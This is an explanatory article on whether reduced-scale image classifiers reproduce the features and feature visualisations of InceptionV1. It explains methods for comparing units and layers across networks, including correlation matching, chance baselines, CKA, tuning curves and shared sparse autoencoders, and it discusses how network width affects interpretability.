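# Do smaller neural networks reproduce the features and feature visualisations of larger ones?

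## What feature visualisation is and what it means to shrink a network

Feature visualisation makes pictures of what the parts of a neural network respond to. A program starts from an image of random noise and alters the pixels, step by step, until a chosen part of the network responds strongly. The final picture is a clue to what that part detects. Most published feature visualisations come from one image classifier, InceptionV1, which dates from 2014. Many researchers lack the time and hardware to train a network of that size from scratch, so they often train a smaller one on less data and look in it for the features reported in the large one. The smaller network may not have those features, and if it does, the pictures of them may look different.

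### One image through a classifier

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, a kind of network that is easiest to understand by following a photograph through it. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced InceptionV1 as GoogLeNet and gave the size of every stage.

The photograph is a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. The first layer has 64 filters, each a small block of weights covering 7 by 7 pixels. The network slides each filter across the picture. At each position, it multiplies the pixel values by the weights, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. Because the filter moves two pixels at a time, it produces a grid of 112 by 112 numbers, called a channel, with high values where the image matches the filter's pattern. From here on, a *unit* means one output channel of a convolutional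 layer or one neuron of a fully connected layer, which produces a single number instead of a grid. A unit's activation is the number or grid of numbers it produces for a given image.

A pooling step then keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which halves the grid, and further filters produce 192 units. Next, the data passes through nine "Inception modules", each of which runs filters of several sizes side by side and stacks their outputs. The grid gets coarser and the number of units grows, from 256 units on a 28 by 28 grid after the first module to 1,024 units on a 7 by 7 grid after the last. The network averages each of those 1,024 grids down to one number, and a fully connected layer turns the 1,024 numbers into 1,000 scores, one for each category, such as Siberian husky or Eskimo dog. Finally, the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.

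A network's *depth* is its number of layers, and its *width* is the number of units in each layer. Szegedy and colleagues count 22 layers with weights in their network. The weights listed in their table add up to about 6.8 million, far fewer than in AlexNet, which had won the same competition two years earlier. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the network's scores fit the labels on about 1.2 million photographs from a collection called ImageNet.

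A *feature* is a property of the input that a unit responds to, such as an edge at a certain angle. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) report that InceptionV1 has units for edges and curves in its early layers and units for floppy ears and wheels in later ones. A feature can also belong to a *direction*, which is a weighted combination of the units in a layer.

### Making the picture

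For any unit and any image, one can calculate which way to nudge each pixel so that the unit responds more. Feature visualisation is the repeated use of that calculation. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, write the goal as

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\,\bigl(a(x) - R(x)\bigr)$$

Here $x$ is an image, which for InceptionV1 means about 150,000 adjustable numbers, and $a(x)$ is the activation it produces in the chosen unit. A convolutional unit has a grid of activations, so one has to choose which to count. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) mostly counted the entire channel rather than a single position. $R(x)$ is a penalty that grows as the image looks less like a photograph. A common choice is total variation, which measures the differences between neighbouring pixels, so a speckled image gets a larger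 penalty than a smooth one. $\arg\max$ denotes the image with the greatest value of activation minus penalty, and $x^{*}$ is that image.

Nobody can solve for $x^{*}$ directly. The program climbs towards it in small steps:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t} - \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial R(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

The image after $t$ steps is $x_t$, and $x_0$ is random noise. The first fraction is the gradient of the activation, which gives how fast the activation would rise if each pixel's value went up slightly. The second is the gradient of the penalty. The numbers $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ set how far the image moves in response to each gradient. Training a network uses much the same arithmetic, but changes the weights instead of the image. The climb stops at a good image that can be reached from the starting noise, which may not be the best possible image.

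Without the penalty $R$, the method does badly. Nguyen and colleagues start from noise and change the image to increase the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet, with no penalty. The network classifies the result as a bell pepper, but a person sees only fine-grained noise. Some penalty or comparable trick is therefore needed to keep the image legible. This matters for any comparison of two networks, because part of every such picture comes from the choice of penalty.

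Dataset examples are found more simply, by running a large set of real photographs through the network and keeping the ones that activate the unit. However, it can be unclear which part of a photograph the unit responds to. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a photograph of a bird on a branch could activate a unit because of the bird or because of the branch. An optimised image avoids this problem, because everything in it is there to raise the activation. But it usually shows one extreme case, and real photographs can correct the impression it gives. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe a unit in the middle of InceptionV1 whose visualisation looks like the top of a dog's head, eyes included. When they made the program produce several different pictures for the same unit, some had no eyes. The dataset examples included a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of dog fur. The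 unit responds to fur texture, but someone who saw only the first picture would think it detects dog heads.

### InceptionV1, unit by unit

In 2020 the online journal Distill began the Circuits thread, a series of articles that aimed to go through InceptionV1 neuron by neuron and understand each one and its connections. The series put the total at around 10,000 neurons, which is a round figure. In the table that Szegedy and colleagues published, the outputs of the convolutional layers and modules add up to 5,808 units. The small filters that reduce the amount of data inside the modules add 1,472, and the class scores add another 1,000. What it means for a network to have "half the units" of InceptionV1 therefore depends on which units are counted.

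The thread found some expected features, such as curve detectors, which come in families where each member responds to curves at a different angle. Other features surprised the researchers, such as high-low frequency detectors. These respond to a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, apparently as a cue to the edge of an object against a blurred background.

Olah and colleagues opened the thread with three claims that they called speculative. The first was that features are the basic unit of neural networks. The second was that weights connect features into *circuits*, small subnetworks that a person can understand by reading the weights. The third, which bears on smaller networks, was *universality*: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They said they had only anecdotal evidence for universality.

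Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, distinguish two versions of the universality claim. They describe a weak version, in which networks arrive at the same algorithms or recurring patterns of computation but may encode them differently, and a strong version, in which the internal representations themselves converge. They add that the degree of convergence depends on the model's size, architecture and training data. Shrinking a network changes its size and architecture, so universality has to be tested before it can be used as a reason to trust a small network.

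### Features without a unit of their own

Features often don't have a unit of their own. For example, unit 55 in InceptionV1's mixed4e module responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether cats and cars might share some subtle property and concluded that they do not, because the visualisation shows whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. A unit that responds to several unrelated things is called *polysemantic*.

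The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has units by representing features as combinations of units. Olah and colleagues give the example of a unit in module mixed4c that detects cars quite cleanly, from wheels below and windows above. The next layer has no clean car unit. Instead, the car feature is spread over several units that mostly detect dogs. This saves a unit, and later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart because the two seldom appear together.

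In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) reproduced the effect in networks small enough to understand completely. They gave a model five features to store in two dimensions. When all five were usually present at once, the model kept the two most important, at right angles to each other, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. Storing more features than dimensions causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, the others look slightly active too. Elhage and colleagues describe such a network as a noisy simulation of a larger one.

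A network with fewer units might lose features, or it might keep them but pack them more tightly into its units, so that visualisations of single units look muddled even though few features are missing. Looking at units one at a time can miss features even in the full-size network. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to split a layer's activations into many directions, only a few of which are active at once, and found additional curve detectors that fill gaps in the known family of units.

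Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models, and that polysemantic units can also arise when a network has enough units for all its features. There is also no settled definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues consider three and work with the one that defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a unit. They admit that this is slightly circular. Under that definition, a small network can contain a feature without having a unit for it, and researchers need the large network to know what to look for. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) argued that the curve units of InceptionV1, and the sparse-autoencoder directions too, are fragments of one continuous structure that represents a curve's angle around the full circle. If so, a narrower network with fewer curve units might just divide the same structure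 into fewer pieces.

### Ways of shrinking an experiment

The *reference network* is the larger, already studied network in such a comparison, usually InceptionV1. A *reduced-scale network* has fewer units or layers, less training data, or both. People shrink an experiment in five ways, each with a different effect.

- Fewer units per layer. The saving is large, because computation grows with the square of the width when one widens every layer together, as Szegedy and colleagues point out. Halving all the widths leaves about a quarter of the work.
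- Fewer layers. InceptionV1 builds some features in stages: Olah and colleagues traced a circuit for dog heads across four layers, with separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right that merge at the end. A shallow network has less room for such a construction.
- Fewer training images. If the network stays the same size, it now has more weights per example and is more likely to memorise its training set.
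- Fewer classes. ImageNet asks a network to tell apart about a hundred kinds of dog, and Olah and colleagues connect this with the large number of dog-related units in InceptionV1. Take the dogs out and there is less reason for those units to form.
- Lower image resolution. The curve detectors in module mixed3b respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. Across an image 32 pixels wide, such a curve departs from a straight line by about two pixels. A network trained on small images may well learn curves, but they will have to be tighter ones.

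One reason to shrink a network is to save computation and human time. Szegedy and colleagues estimated that a few high-end graphics processors of 2014 could train their network within a week, with memory as the main limit. Olah and colleagues mention thousands of hours spent on individual neurons. Small networks also help researchers show that a feature is universal, because they have to find it in many networks, and many small networks are far easier to train than many large ones.

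Suppose someone trains a half-width InceptionV1 on 100 of the 1,000 classes, visualises its units, and finds that the pictures look different from the published ones. The smaller width may be responsible, but so may the data, because the network has seen fewer kinds of object. Chance also plays a part, because the network started from different random weights and saw its images in a different order. Even two networks of identical size would differ to some extent, and measuring how much requires training a second one. Networks that look like independent repeats may not be independent. Szegedy and colleagues trained seven versions of GoogLeNet for their competition entry and reported that all seven started from the same initial weights, mainly because of an oversight.

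Software is the remaining factor, besides network size, that could make the two sets of pictures differ. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made theirs in TensorFlow, one of the two main frameworks for building neural networks, with code that became a library called Lucid. Someone who works in PyTorch, the other framework, is more likely to use Lucent, a rewrite of Lucid. *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in interpretability, recommends Lucent over learning the old version of TensorFlow. No published experiment seems to vary both network size and framework, so their effects have to be inferred from experiments that change one thing at a time.

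## How to test whether two networks have the same feature

Suppose a half-width InceptionV1 has a unit whose feature visualisation looks like a published curve detector. The resemblance is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't establish that the two units respond to the same images. A visualisation shows an extreme case, and two units can share it while responding differently to ordinary photographs. Visualisations that look different are also weak evidence that the units differ, because the penalty and the starting noise affect the pictures too. Anyone who looks through a few hundred pictures from each network will find some that look alike, and a reader who sees only the chosen pair can't know how many others the researcher rejected.

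A better test gives both networks the same images and compares their responses.

### Matching units by their responses

Run $m$ test images through both networks. A unit in the reference network produces activations $a_1, \dots, a_m$, and a unit in the reduced-scale network produces $b_1, \dots, b_m$. The correlation between them is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(b_i - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i - \bar b)^2}}$$

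where $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the averages. It equals 1 when the two sets of activations rise and fall in exact proportion, and it is near 0 when they are unrelated. The overall size of the activations makes no difference. Convolutional units produce grids, so one either compares the grids position by position or reduces each to a single number, such as its largest value.

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) applied this measure to four networks of nearly the same design as AlexNet, all trained on ImageNet from different random weights. The networks' accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. The researchers paired units between networks in two ways. One-to-many matching pairs each unit in one network with the most correlated unit in the same layer of the other, so several units can share a partner. In one-to-one matching, every unit gets its own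 partner, and an algorithm chooses the pairs that maximise the sum of the correlations.

Some units had nearly perfect counterparts, but many had none. In the first layer, 17% of units had no match with a correlation above 0.5. The share rose to 37% in the second layer, 63% in the third and 92% in the fourth, then fell to 75% in the fifth. These networks differed only in their seeds, so a smaller network that fails to match most of a larger one's middle-layer units may be doing no worse than a second full-size network trained from a different seed.

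One-to-one matching can leave a unit without a good match even when both networks represent the same things equally well. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six units to cover the variety of human faces where another uses five, so the sixth unit would get an almost unrelated partner. When the layers differ in size, some units must go unmatched. If the reference layer has 256 units and the reduced one has 128, at least 128 reference units have no partner, whatever the small network has learned. One-to-many matching works at any width, but it is more likely to find good matches by chance.

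### How good a match luck can produce

Imagine looking for a partner for one unit among $N$ candidates that have nothing to do with it. Each correlation will be slightly above or below zero by accident, typically by about $1/\sqrt{m}$. The search keeps the largest, and for independent candidates that is roughly

$$r_{\text{best}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{m}}$$

With 100 test images, this gives about 0.29 for a layer of 64 units and 0.39 for a layer of 2,048. The formula slightly overestimates the averages, which are nearer 0.23 and 0.34, but the gap between the two layers is about the same. A search in the larger network therefore finds better matches even when no true match exists.

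The direction of the search matters for the same reason. Each unit in the small network has 2,048 possible matches in the reference network, but each unit in the reference network has only 64 in the small one. This makes it easier to find that the large network contains the small one's features than that the small network has kept the large one's, which is usually what researchers want to know.

With 10,000 images, the two figures drop to about 0.03 and 0.04. However, the formula assumes well-behaved activations, and many units respond strongly to only a few images. If two units each respond to a single image out of 100, and it happens to be the same image, their correlation is close to 1. Searching for the best combination of units raises the chance level further, because there are far more combinations than units. *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, a 2015 statistics paper, covers the largest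 accidental correlation in that more general case.

It is safer to measure luck than to calculate it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, do so by shuffling. They scramble the order of the images for one network only, so that its response to a clock, say, now sits beside the other network's response to a dog. They repeat the whole search on the scrambled data and record the best score. After, for example, 200 shuffles, the score that only 5% of them exceed becomes a threshold $\tau$, and the corrected score is

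$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right)$$

for any measure $s$ whose maximum is 1. Their experiments compare layers, but nothing in the procedure prevents its use on units. In the example above, the thresholds would be about 0.31 for 64 candidates and 0.39 for 2,048. A raw correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.28 in the small network and 0.18 in the large one.

Shuffling does not control for the similarity that networks have before training. Two untrained convolutional networks given the same photographs will agree to some extent, since even a random filter responds more to a busy street than to a clear sky. To measure this similarity, one can run the same search in a copy of the reduced-scale network with random weights. If the trained network contains no better match than the untrained copy, training has not produced the feature. Both have the same number of units, so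 the search has the same number of chances in each to find a match by luck. Because random weights vary, several untrained copies are better than one.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) made this comparison for whole layers in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. The early layers of networks trained on different collections were similar to each other, and much less similar to those of untrained networks.

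### Features spread over several units

If no unit in the small network matches a curve detector in the reference network, even by a lenient standard, the small network may still represent curves through superposition, along a direction that combines several units. If the feature is the sum of $k$ independent units with equal variance, its correlation with each of them is $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is 0.5 for four units and 0.25 for sixteen. With 100 images, a search over single units can turn up a correlation of 0.25 by chance, so it would miss the feature. But the sum of those sixteen units reproduces the feature exactly, and the next layer can compute that sum with its weights.

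One way to test for a shared feature is to predict a unit in one network from a weighted sum of units in the other. Li and colleagues did this with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. In the first layer, which has 96 units, they could predict each unit from an average of 4.7 units in the other network, with an error about 38% higher than when all 96 could contribute. In the second layer, the average was 2.5 units and the error rose by only about 5%. They concluded that the networks share small groups of features but divide each group among units differently. From the third layer onwards, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and they could not explain why. Their experiment therefore cannot show whether a feature in these deeper layers is missing from the other network or encoded in a way that a weighted sum doesn't capture.

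Prediction can also succeed when the network lacks the feature. If a layer has 2,048 units and there are 100 images, some weighted sum of the units will generally fit any list of 100 numbers perfectly, including random ones. Kornblith and colleagues proved a general form of this: a similarity score that is unchanged by every reversible linear remixing of the units gives the same result for all layers that can fit any such list. Researchers therefore have to fit the weights on some images and test them on others. If the prediction then fails in the smaller network but succeeds in a second full-size network, that is much better evidence that the smaller network lost the feature than the absence of a matching unit is.

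### Comparing whole layers with CKA

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, avoids the matching problem by comparing layers as a whole. Let $X$ be a table with one row per image and one column per unit of the reference layer, and let $Y$ be the same kind of table for the reduced-scale layer. Centre both tables by subtracting each column's average from it. Linear CKA is then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\mathsf T} X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\mathsf T} X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\mathsf T} Y \rVert_F}$$

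The symbol $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ means the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared overlap between every unit of one layer and every unit of the other, and the denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. Equivalently, one can make a table for each network of how similarly it responds to each pair of images, and CKA measures how similar the two tables are. Both tables have as many rows as there are images, so the layers can have different widths. CKA stays the same if the units are reordered or if the features are rotated so that each one lies across several units.

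Kornblith and colleagues tested linear CKA on ten networks of identical design, each with ten layers. For each layer, they checked whether the most similar layer in another network was the one in the same position. It was 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, 45.4% with linear regression, and 1.4% with one version of canonical correlation analysis, an older technique.

A layer's CKA score is still weak evidence about any one feature in it. If a reference layer has 100 independent features of equal strength and a reduced-scale layer has 99 of them, CKA is $\sqrt{99/100}$, or 0.995, even though the missing feature could be the curve detector under study. The problem is worse when features differ in strength, because CKA gives most weight to the directions along which activations vary most. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, found that in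 networks that are large for their training set, a single direction can account for most of the variation in a layer. CKA then mainly reflects whether the two networks share that direction, so the score can be low even if they have many features in common.

Width inflates CKA as well. For layers of pure random noise with $p$ and $q$ units, the expected score on $m$ images is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p\,q}{(m+p)(m+q)}}$$

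On 100 images, the chance level of CKA is 0.39 for two layers of 64 units and 0.61 when one of them has 2,048. On 10,000 images, it falls to below 0.01 and about 0.03. Real layers behave like narrower ones because their units' responses overlap, and the chance level depends on this effective number of dimensions, according to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026). *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) tests a corrected, "debiased" version of CKA on random tables with between 10 and 250,000 columns. The debiased score showed no false similarity, while the ordinary one was highly sensitive to the number of columns. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith also use an unbiased estimate, averaged over batches of 256 images to save memory.

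Picking units at random from the wider layer until the widths are equal introduces the opposite error, since *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) showed that CKA falls when one samples fewer units from the same layer.

Researchers who don't know which layers correspond often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score, which gives deeper networks more chances of a high score by luck. Gröger and colleagues applied their shuffling correction to earlier evidence that vision and language models grow more alike as they get better. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed at about 0.85 for a different score, based only on whether two networks give each image the same nearest neighbours. *From Plato to Aristotle* suggests that the correction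 may itself have removed a real trend in CKA, because the threshold for a maximum tends to follow whichever pair of layers has the highest chance level. Someone comparing InceptionV1 with a narrower copy can avoid this problem by deciding in advance to compare mixed3b with mixed3b.

### Tuning curves

These measures can be used without any idea of what the feature is. To make a tuning curve, the researcher has to guess what the feature is first, then draw stimuli that vary in one property and plot the unit's response against that property.

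The best-known case is the family of ten curve detectors in InceptionV1's module mixed3b. Researchers first rotated photographs and recorded each unit's response. Each response formed a bell-shaped bump around a preferred orientation, and where one unit's response faded, another's began. The researchers then drew curves so that they could vary orientation and curvature separately, and recorded the activation for each drawing. The drawings that worked best raised activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs, and their orientation and curvature resembled those in the units' feature visualisations.

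A unit that responds to curves may also respond to anything with the right slant. To check this, the researchers drew angles made of two straight lines. The units responded most to the angles closest to their preferred curve, and more strongly as the researchers gradually rounded the corners. Colour and brightness made little difference.

They also tested unit 379 on ordinary photographs. Without seeing the activations, one researcher sorted more than 800 images into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and images with no curve. The images that activated the unit strongly contained curves. But the unit was active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and many of the weak cases had no obvious curve. When the researchers weighted images by their contribution to the unit's average output, curves and imperfect curves made up 55%. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and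 noise, partly because they looked more closely and found faint curves that the labeller had missed.

To repeat the test on a smaller network, one runs the same drawings through both networks and divides each unit's activations by their standard deviation on the same photographs. One can then compare the units' preferred orientations, the widths of their response peaks and the range of radii each unit tolerates. If the small network takes smaller images, the drawings have to shrink too. The test works for networks of any width, but units can still match by chance. Every unit, trained or not, responds most to *some* orientation, so a peak alone is weak evidence of a curve detector. A real curve detector should keep its peak when the colour or line thickness changes, and should respond less to angles than to curves. The untrained copy should go through the same tests.

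A fair comparison must allow for some oddities in the reference measurements. The mixed3b curve detectors leave two wide gaps in the orientations they cover. Units that respond to curves at two orientations partly fill these gaps, as do detectors that a later study found with a sparse autoencoder, so a similar gap in a small network doesn't necessarily mean that it has lost those orientations. In the layers before mixed3b, curve detectors also respond weakly to a curve turned by 180 degrees, so a unit in a small network that does the same may resemble those earlier detectors more than the ones in mixed3b. Barely visible changes in a drawing also shifted activations by several standard deviations, so a coarse set of drawings can give a misleading plot.

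Tuning curves can also mislead about what the feature is. Unit 406 in the next module, mixed4a, looks like a detector of upward-facing curves that also responds at two other angles. In photographs, it turned out to respond to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. The drawings used for the tuning curve contained no cups, so the curve could not show this. A feature such as a dog's head has no obvious single property to vary.

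### One sparse autoencoder for several networks

A sparse autoencoder can find features that are spread across several units, without anyone having to guess what the features are. Its encoder turns a layer's activations into a long list of numbers, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from that list. If each network has its own separately trained autoencoder, entry 12 in one list has no connection with entry 12 in the other, so the features still have to be matched. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) solves this by making the networks share one list.

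Each network $j$ has its own encoder and its own decoder $D^{(j)}$, so the networks can have different widths. At each training step, the program picks one network at random and encodes its activations for a batch of images into the shared list $Z$, keeping only the largest entries. From $Z$ it then rebuilds the activations of *every* network for those images, and adds up the errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j} \lVert A^{(j)} - Z D^{(j)} \rVert_F$$

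Here $A^{(j)}$ is the table of network $j$'s real activations. The program uses the total error to adjust the encoder and decoder of the network it picked, then repeats with another random choice. An entry lowers the total error most if it helps rebuild the activations of all the networks, so training pushes each entry towards the same meaning in every network.

After training, one encodes a set of test images from each network separately and counts how often each entry is active. Thasarathan and colleagues compare these counts using firing entropy, which is 1 when an entry is active equally often in all the networks and 0 when it is active in only one. For two networks with counts of 900 and 100, it is about 0.47. An entry could be active 500 times in each network but on entirely different images, so they also measure the co-firing proportion, which is the share of an entry's activations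 in one network that coincide with activations in all the others. An entry that is often active for the reference network and almost never for the small one would be a candidate for a lost feature, even if no single unit in either network represented it.

Thasarathan and colleagues tried the method on the final layers of three vision models, DinoV2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer, and found many shared entries. They chose the models for their different training methods, not their sizes, so we don't yet know how well the method works on networks of very unequal size. A wider network has more activations to rebuild, so it will add more to the total error and have more influence on the list unless the error is averaged over units.

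The method is also biased towards finding agreement, since training rewards entries that work for every network. When Thasarathan and colleagues trained ordinary autoencoders on each model separately, only 23% to 38% of the shared entries, depending on the model, had a reasonably close counterpart in those autoencoders. They take this as a sign that joint training discovers concepts that separate training misses, but it could equally mean that the list depends heavily on how one trains the autoencoder. Repeating the joint training with an untrained copy of the small network would show how much sharing the method produces when that network has no learned features.

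The shared list also gives a better way to compare feature visualisations. One can optimise an image for each network to activate the same entry, so the images are paired by the networks' responses before anyone looks at them. For one entry that was active on brown grass, some of the models' images included birds.

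## What changes when a network is made narrower or shallower

Narrowing a network can make visualisations of its single units easier to read, while its layers as a whole hold less detail about the images. Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019) found this in *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*, which compared narrow and wide networks of nearly equal accuracy.

### An atlas of a whole layer

Each network had four convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. The two networks in the first comparison differed only in the penultimate layer, which feeds the class scores and had 20 units in one network and 2,048 in the other. After training on MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits, both networks classified 99.0% of the test digits correctly.

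To see what the layer as a whole responds to, they made *activation atlases*, which are maps built out of feature visualisations:

1. Run the training images through the network and record the layer's activations for each one. In the wide network, that gives 2,048 numbers per image.
2. Reduce each list of numbers to two with a program called UMAP, which tries to keep similar lists close together. Every image is now a dot on a flat map.
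3. Lay a grid of 15 by 15 cells over the map and average the activations of the images in each cell. Rescale the averages so that the directions in which the layer varies most don't swamp the rest.
4. For each cell, optimise an image until the layer's activations point in the same direction as the cell's average.
5. Put each optimised image in its cell.

An atlas shows directions across many units, which images of single units do not show. For comparison, Gilboa and Gur-Ari also picked units at random and optimised an image for each.

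Both networks' maps had one cluster per digit. The wide network's clusters also contained smaller clusters for 4s whose top closes into a triangle, 2s with a loop, and 7s with a line through the stem. The narrow network's map had no such smaller clusters, but its pictures of single units looked like digits, while the wide network's did not.

The second comparison used images of digits shifted sideways by every possible number of pixels, with pixels pushed off one edge reappearing at the other. The narrow network reached 96.0% accuracy and the wide one 96.8%. In the wide network, the images of each digit formed a ring, and an image's place on the ring depended on its shift. The narrow network's map did not clearly show the shift, which a network doesn't need to identify the digit.

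The CIFAR-10 networks differed in the width of every layer, not just the penultimate one. The network of width 64 reached 83% accuracy, and the network of width 2,048 reached 82%. The wide network's atlas separated cars by colour and horses by the direction they faced. Its individual units were again harder to interpret than the narrow network's.

Two checks suggest that this detail comes from training. An atlas of an untrained network had no clusters, and its images were unreadable. An atlas made from the raw MNIST pixels had clusters, because the digits are easy to tell apart, but the clusters were less distinct and the smaller ones were not visible.

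A small network can have clean-looking units even if it has lost distinctions that the large one makes. A layer with 20 units for ten digits has little room to represent anything besides the digits, which may be why its units look like digits. A researcher who visualised only single units would rate the narrow network as the better source of features.

Gilboa and Gur-Ari also tested whether the extra detail was useful. They trained networks on one task, froze every layer except the last, and retrained the last layer on another task. In one version, the networks first learned to identify a digit's shift and then had to identify the digit. The networks ranged from one hidden layer of 2,000 units to 20 hidden layers of 250, so that all had about the same number of weights. Accuracy on the shifts hardly depended on width, but accuracy on the digits rose steeply with it, especially up to 784 units,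 the number of pixels in the image. At that width, the network did about as well as a linear classifier trained on the pixels.

Here the narrow networks were also the deep ones, so the extra layers may have discarded the digits. A second version of the experiment avoids this problem. Convolutional networks with narrow or wide penultimate layers learned to sort CIFAR-100 images into aquatic mammals, fish and flowers. A new classifier then had to use the penultimate layer's outputs to tell apart the 15 finer classes within those groups. Again, greater width made little difference to performance on the first task but improved it on the second. However, a wider layer gives the new classifier more inputs, regardless of what the network has learned. Gilboa and Gur-Ari did not run the transfer test on an untrained wide layer, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from the extra inputs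 alone.

Their finding about single units is also limited, because they judged legibility themselves, by eye, and only in a fully connected layer right before the class scores. Most of the published InceptionV1 features are in convolutional layers much earlier in the network.

### Evidence that wider layers have clearer units

If networks use superposition, we would expect units to become cleaner as a layer gets wider, which is the opposite of what Gilboa and Gur-Ari saw. This happens in toy models. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability research, describes an experiment in which layers with more neurons had fewer polysemantic ones but required more computation.

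There is also some evidence from a real image classifier, obtained with a technique called network dissection. The technique uses photographs in which people have labelled every pixel with concepts such as colours, textures and objects. For each unit, a program marks the parts of each photograph where the unit's activation is unusually high, then measures how well those parts overlap with the pixels labelled with each concept, such as "dog" or "grass". If the overlap is large enough, the unit counts as a detector of that concept.

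*Network Dissection* (2017) describes a preliminary test of width in AlexNet, which widened the last convolutional layer from 256 units to 768. The wider network, trained to recognise types of scene, was within half a percentage point of the original's accuracy but had detectors for many more concepts. Widening the layer to 1,024 and 2,048 units did not significantly increase the number of concepts detected. A longer version of the paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), also widened most of the earlier layers and found more concepts there too. It suggests that the plateau could reflect a limit either on how well AlexNet can separate concepts or on how many concepts help with recognising scenes.

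Besides changing the width, the researchers removed AlexNet's fully connected layers and connected the averaged channels directly to the class scores, so the gain between 256 and 768 units could come from that change rather than from the added width. The comparisons among 768, 1,024 and 2,048 units are cleaner, and they showed that width had little effect. Network dissection is also a narrow measure. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) objects that it can find only the concepts in its labelled collection, that it looks only at single units, and that matching a concept is not the same as being interpretable.

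Another experiment in the longer dissection paper helps to explain how such results can disagree. The researchers replaced the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of those units. The mixing was a rotation, which can be undone exactly, so no information was lost. After they retrained the layers above, accuracy was 51.7% with the mixtures and 51.9% with the original units, but the mixtures had detectors for 80% fewer concepts. The task therefore does not force features to line up with units, and whether they do can depend on details of training. Batch normalisation, which standardises each unit's activations during training, significantly reduced the number of concepts with a detector in a network of the same width, while accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%.

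### Settings that make widths comparable

Training settings matter even more when the width changes, because the same settings can have different effects at different widths. The reason is easiest to see in the last step of a network with one output. If the last hidden layer has $N$ units, the output is

$$f = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{N}} \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, \phi(h_i)$$

Here $h_i$ is the total input to unit $i$, $\phi$ replaces negative values with zero, and $w_i$ is the weight from that unit to the output. $\alpha$ sets the overall scale. In the standard set-up, $\alpha = 1$, and dividing by $\sqrt{N}$ keeps the network's output before training at about the same size whatever the width.

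During training, one wants the output to change at the same rate in every network. This requires a learning rate, or step size, of $\eta_0/\alpha^2$, where $\eta_0$ is a constant. The inputs to the hidden units then change at a rate proportional to

$$\frac{\eta_0}{\alpha\sqrt{N}}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, each unit changes more slowly the wider the layer is. Many units contribute to the output, so each has to change only a little to correct it. In the limit of infinite width, the units don't change at all, and the network never learns features of its own. The maximal update parameterisation, or μP, sets $\alpha = 1/\sqrt{N}$, which cancels the effect of width, so units change by about the same amount at every width.

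Gilboa and Gur-Ari did not use μP. For MNIST, they kept the learning rate at 0.01 for both widths, but the starting weights from each unit to the output were smaller in the wide network by a factor of $\sqrt{2048/20}$, or about ten. The training signal reaches a unit through those weights, so at the start each unit in the wide layer received a signal about a tenth as strong. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, the factor was about 5.7. The illegible units in their wide networks may be units whose weights changed little from their random starting values during training. Gilboa and Gur-Ari discuss this problem for extremely wide networks and suggest that the learned features might then lie in the few directions that the final classifier uses. Repeating their comparison with μP would show whether the extra units themselves make single units harder to read.

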